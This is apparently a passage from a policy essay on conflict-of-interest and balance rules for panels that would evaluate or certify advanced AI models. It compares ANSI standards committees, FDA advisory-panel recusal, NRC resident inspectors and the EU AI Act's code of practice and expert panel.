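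A stalled committee would do more damage under an affirmative safety requirement. If a lawsuit over an AI panel's balance left it without a quorum, every new model would have to wait, so a rule meant to prevent a ban would effectively impose one. Congress could prevent this by keeping outgoing members in their seats until a court settles any challenge to their successors, or by letting an agency head decide in the meantime.

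The official who makes the appointments can also change what counts as balance. Murphy relied heavily on the committee's charter and on its "membership balance plan", which sets out the expertise the committee needs. The federal regulation that required such plans lapsed in December 2025. The committee now has a new charter (Pkhakadze 2026, *CDC vaccine advisory panel revises charter, broadens membership criteria and review scope*). Critics think it could let Kennedy further restrict access to vaccines (CIDRAP, *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*). A legislature that wanted a lasting balance on an AI panel would have to write the criteria into the law itself.

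### Seats for producers, users and everyone else

Much American safety regulation begins with private committees, which write standards for products such as ladders, boilers and electrical wiring. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that run these committees. Its rules require committees to admit anyone directly affected by a standard, to consider and try to resolve every objection, and to offer an appeal. ANSI's appeal bodies examine whether a committee followed its procedures, not whether the standard is technically right.

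ANSI also requires a balance of interests. Each committee member belongs to an interest category, usually producer, user or general interest. On a committee that writes a safety standard, no category should normally hold more than a third of the seats. A committee of 12 should therefore normally have at most four members from any one category, or exactly four from each if there are only three categories.

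For an AI standard, the producers might be four employees of AI companies. The users might come from a bank, a hospital, a software firm and a government department. The general-interest members might be two professors, an evaluator and someone from a charity. If three of the four members in each category had taken the same courses and shared the same fears about AI, nine of the 12 members would belong to one community, and the committee would still satisfy the limit.

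One group could gain control of a standard without anyone planning it. A common voting rule requires approval from two-thirds of those voting, so if all 12 members of a committee vote, eight can pass a standard and five can block it. If half the qualified people in every interest category belonged to the AI safety community, and ANSI's procedures amounted to drawing names at random, the community would have about a one-in-five chance of holding the eight votes needed to pass a standard alone and about a four-in-five chance of holding the five needed to block one.

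However, the other half would have the same chances. Five sceptics could block an impossibly strict standard, and five worried members could block a feeble one. The voting rule protects critics more than the categories do, provided that enough critics are qualified and willing to serve. Its drawback is deadlock, which would become another way to bring about a ban if the law forbade release until a standard existed.

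American antitrust law can penalize companies that pack a standards vote to protect their business. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, learned that the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and won by 394 votes to 390. They had broken none of the association's rules, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld their liability under antitrust law. The court limited its reasoning to people with an economic interest in the outcome, so volunteers with no such interest who sincerely believed plastic conduit was dangerous could have voted the same way without facing that liability.

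Federal agencies adopt these private standards under Circular A-119, in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells them to use consensus standards instead of writing their own unless this would be unlawful or impractical. A standard qualifies only if the organisation behind it provides openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. A code that evaluators wrote for themselves, such as AEF-1, would have trouble meeting the condition on balance. But the circular only states a preference, so an agency in a hurry may still adopt a standard that doesn't qualify.

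ANSI's categories would help stop incumbents from protecting themselves, since four developers could not outvote the other eight members. They would do little about ideological capture. A standards body may add categories and could reserve seats for people who doubt that AI threatens human survival, but somebody would then have to decide whose doubts were genuine.

### Disclosure and recusal

Outside experts who advise the American FDA on new drugs are subject to the same criminal conflict-of-interest law as federal employees. They may not take part in a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, an employer or any organisation with which they are negotiating for a job. If METR had been a federal committee, this law would have barred the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic from assessing it.

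The agency can grant a waiver when it needs an adviser's expertise badly enough. The National Memo claims that a demonstrated intellectual bias also requires a waiver, but the federal waiver rules deal with financial interests, so an adviser with strong opinions and no financial interest doesn't need one.

In 2009 the FDA withdrew an invitation to Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist who was due to help review the anti-clotting drug prasugrel, because of his published opinions. He had criticised the evidence for the drug, and its manufacturer, Eli Lilly, had raised this with the agency. The remaining panellists voted unanimously for approval, and the FDA later admitted that dropping Kaul had been a mistake. If AI developers could have evaluators removed for "bias", they would have a strong incentive to target the most critical ones.

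Medical societies have found a narrower way to deal with experts' opinions. In 2010 Gordon Guyatt and colleagues described new rules for the American College of Chest Physicians' guidelines on preventing blood clots. The rules gave intellectual conflicts of interest the same weight as financial ones. An expert who had written a study bearing directly on a recommendation had a conflict and was not supposed to help decide that recommendation. A specialist in research methods with no such conflict led each chapter. On an AI panel, this rule would stop the inventor of a test from voting on its pass mark, but not a colleague who shared the inventor's view of the danger and had never published on the test.

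The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have stricter rules than most on financial conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman reports that they treat a panellist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. Such panellists may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Under a rule like this, Goodfire could explain what it had found inside an OpenAI model but could not vote on whether the model should pass if Anthropic still owned part of Goodfire.

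Journals rely on disclosure, and the common policy of medical editors lists intellectual beliefs among the possible causes of a conflict of interest. Their standard disclosure form covers the previous 36 months and includes unpaid positions in societies and advocacy groups as well as fees and shares. An evaluator would have to disclose a seat on the board of an effective altruist charity, but not that they had absorbed the charity's outlook from friends.

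### Inspectors who work inside the plant

Advocates of embedded evaluators often compare them with the resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at every American nuclear power plant. The NRC pays these inspectors, bars them from owning shares in the companies it regulates, and moves them to another site after at most seven years. Plants must give them an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

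This is much stronger than the arrangement at OpenAI, where the company approves which employees Apollo's evaluators may interview. Moving people every few years would also limit the friendships that worry Edwards and Chiodo.

But all of these rules guard against an inspector becoming too sympathetic to the plant. An inspector who already believed nuclear power was intolerable would take that belief to the next site. The NRC limits the effect of such beliefs mainly by restricting what an inspector can decide. Inspectors compare the plant with its licence and with published rules, their superiors review serious findings, and the company can contest them. This protection depends on fairly specific rules, and AI evaluators have few settled rules to apply.

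The NRC can also recruit engineers with no particular attachment to the industry or its opponents and train them as inspectors, because it has more than 50 sites to staff and can offer a career. An AI agency could eventually do this too, but it would have to borrow its first instructors from the laboratories and the existing evaluators.

### How Europe chose its experts

The European Union has gone furthest in using outside experts to write rules for advanced AI. Its AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. The European Commission invited anyone with a relevant interest to take part, and almost 1,000 participants joined, including developers, academics, rights-holders and campaigners. In September 2024 the Commission named 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups to draft the code. It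 chose them for their expertise and independence from the model developers, and considered gender and nationality, but did not try to balance their opinions about how dangerous AI is.

Several of the chairs and vice-chairs were close to the AI safety community. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could cause human extinction, chaired the group on technical measures against risk. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped found Britain's AI Safety Institute. Another group's vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI. But Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance, and the experts on copyright and transparency came mostly from law and computer science.

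The loudest complaints were that the process favored large developers or that the drafts neglected some risks, although a critic of the AI safety community might have expected these experts to produce something close to a ban. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, said that the large developers had privileged access, including their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. Reporters Without Borders had already left the process because it thought the drafts neglected the threat to reliable information.

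The final code, published in July 2025, requires companies to assess four specified dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list closely matches the AI safety community's priorities, which suggests that the experts' outlook affected what was included. But it leaves out discrimination, which also suited companies that preferred not to answer for it, so the list alone can't show which influence was stronger. Each company writes its own criteria for accepting a risk, so the code gives no one, including its drafters, a fixed threshold for refusing a model.

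OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The experts could not make the code official themselves, because the Commission and the member states first had to judge it adequate. Publishing each draft also gave outsiders several chances to object. These safeguards made it easier for others to see and resist what the drafters wanted, though they did not make the drafters less alike.

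The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and in June 2025 the Commission advertised for 60 of them. Members must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers, and the Commission must aim for a fair mix of men and women and of nationalities. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission decides what to do. As with the code, the rules include nothing about balance between points of view. Sixty people from many countries will probably disagree with each other more than a dozen people from one city would, but their nationalities won't make much difference if most of them learned about AI risk from the same few institutions.

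### What an AI verification body could adopt

The organisations that might certify AI models, under California's new auditor laws or a future federal one, could copy some of these rules immediately.

| Rule | Financial interest | Shared belief | Could an AI body use it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure covering four years, job talks and donors' shareholdings | Exposes it | Misses it, apart from formal posts | Yes |
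| No vote for anyone with a tie to the developer or a rival | Removes it from the vote | Misses it | Yes, on a small scale |
| Published drafts, with an answer to each objection | Helps outsiders to notice it | Helps outsiders to notice it | Yes |
| A third of the seats at most for each economic category | Stops one industry from dominating | Misses it | Partly, because few users can assess an advanced model |
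| Rotation between developers | Limits friendships | Misses it | No, there are too few trained teams |
| Balanced points of view | Depends on the charter | Could correct it | Only if the body can find qualified dissenters |

The shortage of qualified people becomes severe when a body applies several exclusions at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people could judge a safety case for an advanced model. If 60% had worked for a developer in the past four years, excluding them would leave 120. If 60% of those 120 depended on Coefficient Giving for funding, excluding them too would leave 48. A 12-member panel would need a quarter of the remaining people, some of whom might not want the job.

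Excluding people by funder can also bias a panel in a different direction. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, arguing that the money compromised their independence. Scientists employed by the industries it regulated could still serve. A federal court struck the policy down in 2020 because the agency had not adequately explained it. A rule that excluded Coefficient's grantees but left AI companies' own consultants eligible would have a similar effect.

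Using fewer specialists would be a better answer to the shortage. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends medical screening, consists mainly of experts in primary care and prevention. Radiologists may comment on its advice about mammograms, but the Task Force decides it. An AI body could likewise let evaluators present the evidence to a panel of statisticians, engineers from other safety-critical industries and people experienced in weighing uncertain studies. The evaluators would still influence what the panel saw, and some members would need months of training. But critics could help choose the members without having to find a sceptic who had spent years testing models. If elected officials decided how much risk was acceptable, the panel would also have fewer value judgements to make.

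These rules do not screen anyone for belief, and there are good reasons not to try. American law generally forbids agencies from choosing career civil servants by political affiliation. In Britain, an appeal tribunal held in 2009 that a conviction about the moral urgency of climate change could be a protected philosophical belief, and a longtermist might claim the same protection. Officials would also struggle to apply a test of belief, because candidates could truthfully say that they had never joined anything.

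Another objection is that some people fear AI because of what they have learned about it, and excluding them would be like excluding vaccine researchers who think vaccines work. Kennedy replaced a committee he considered captured with members who seemed just as committed to the opposing side. An administration that denounces effective altruism on social media would be strongly tempted to do the same to an AI panel, and its successor could reverse the purge.

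A body could avoid some of this by asking candidates about the work instead of their affiliations. Each could estimate how likely a current model was to cause a given harm and say what evidence would change their mind. Whoever made the appointments could then choose competent people with a range of answers, and publish the answers so that others could compare them with later votes. Candidates would still be judged on their opinions, but on opinions that bear directly on the decision, much as the Advisory Committee Act intends. They could shade their answers to win a seat. A record of their earlier forecasts would make that harder, though many good statisticians and engineers have never made forecasts about AI.
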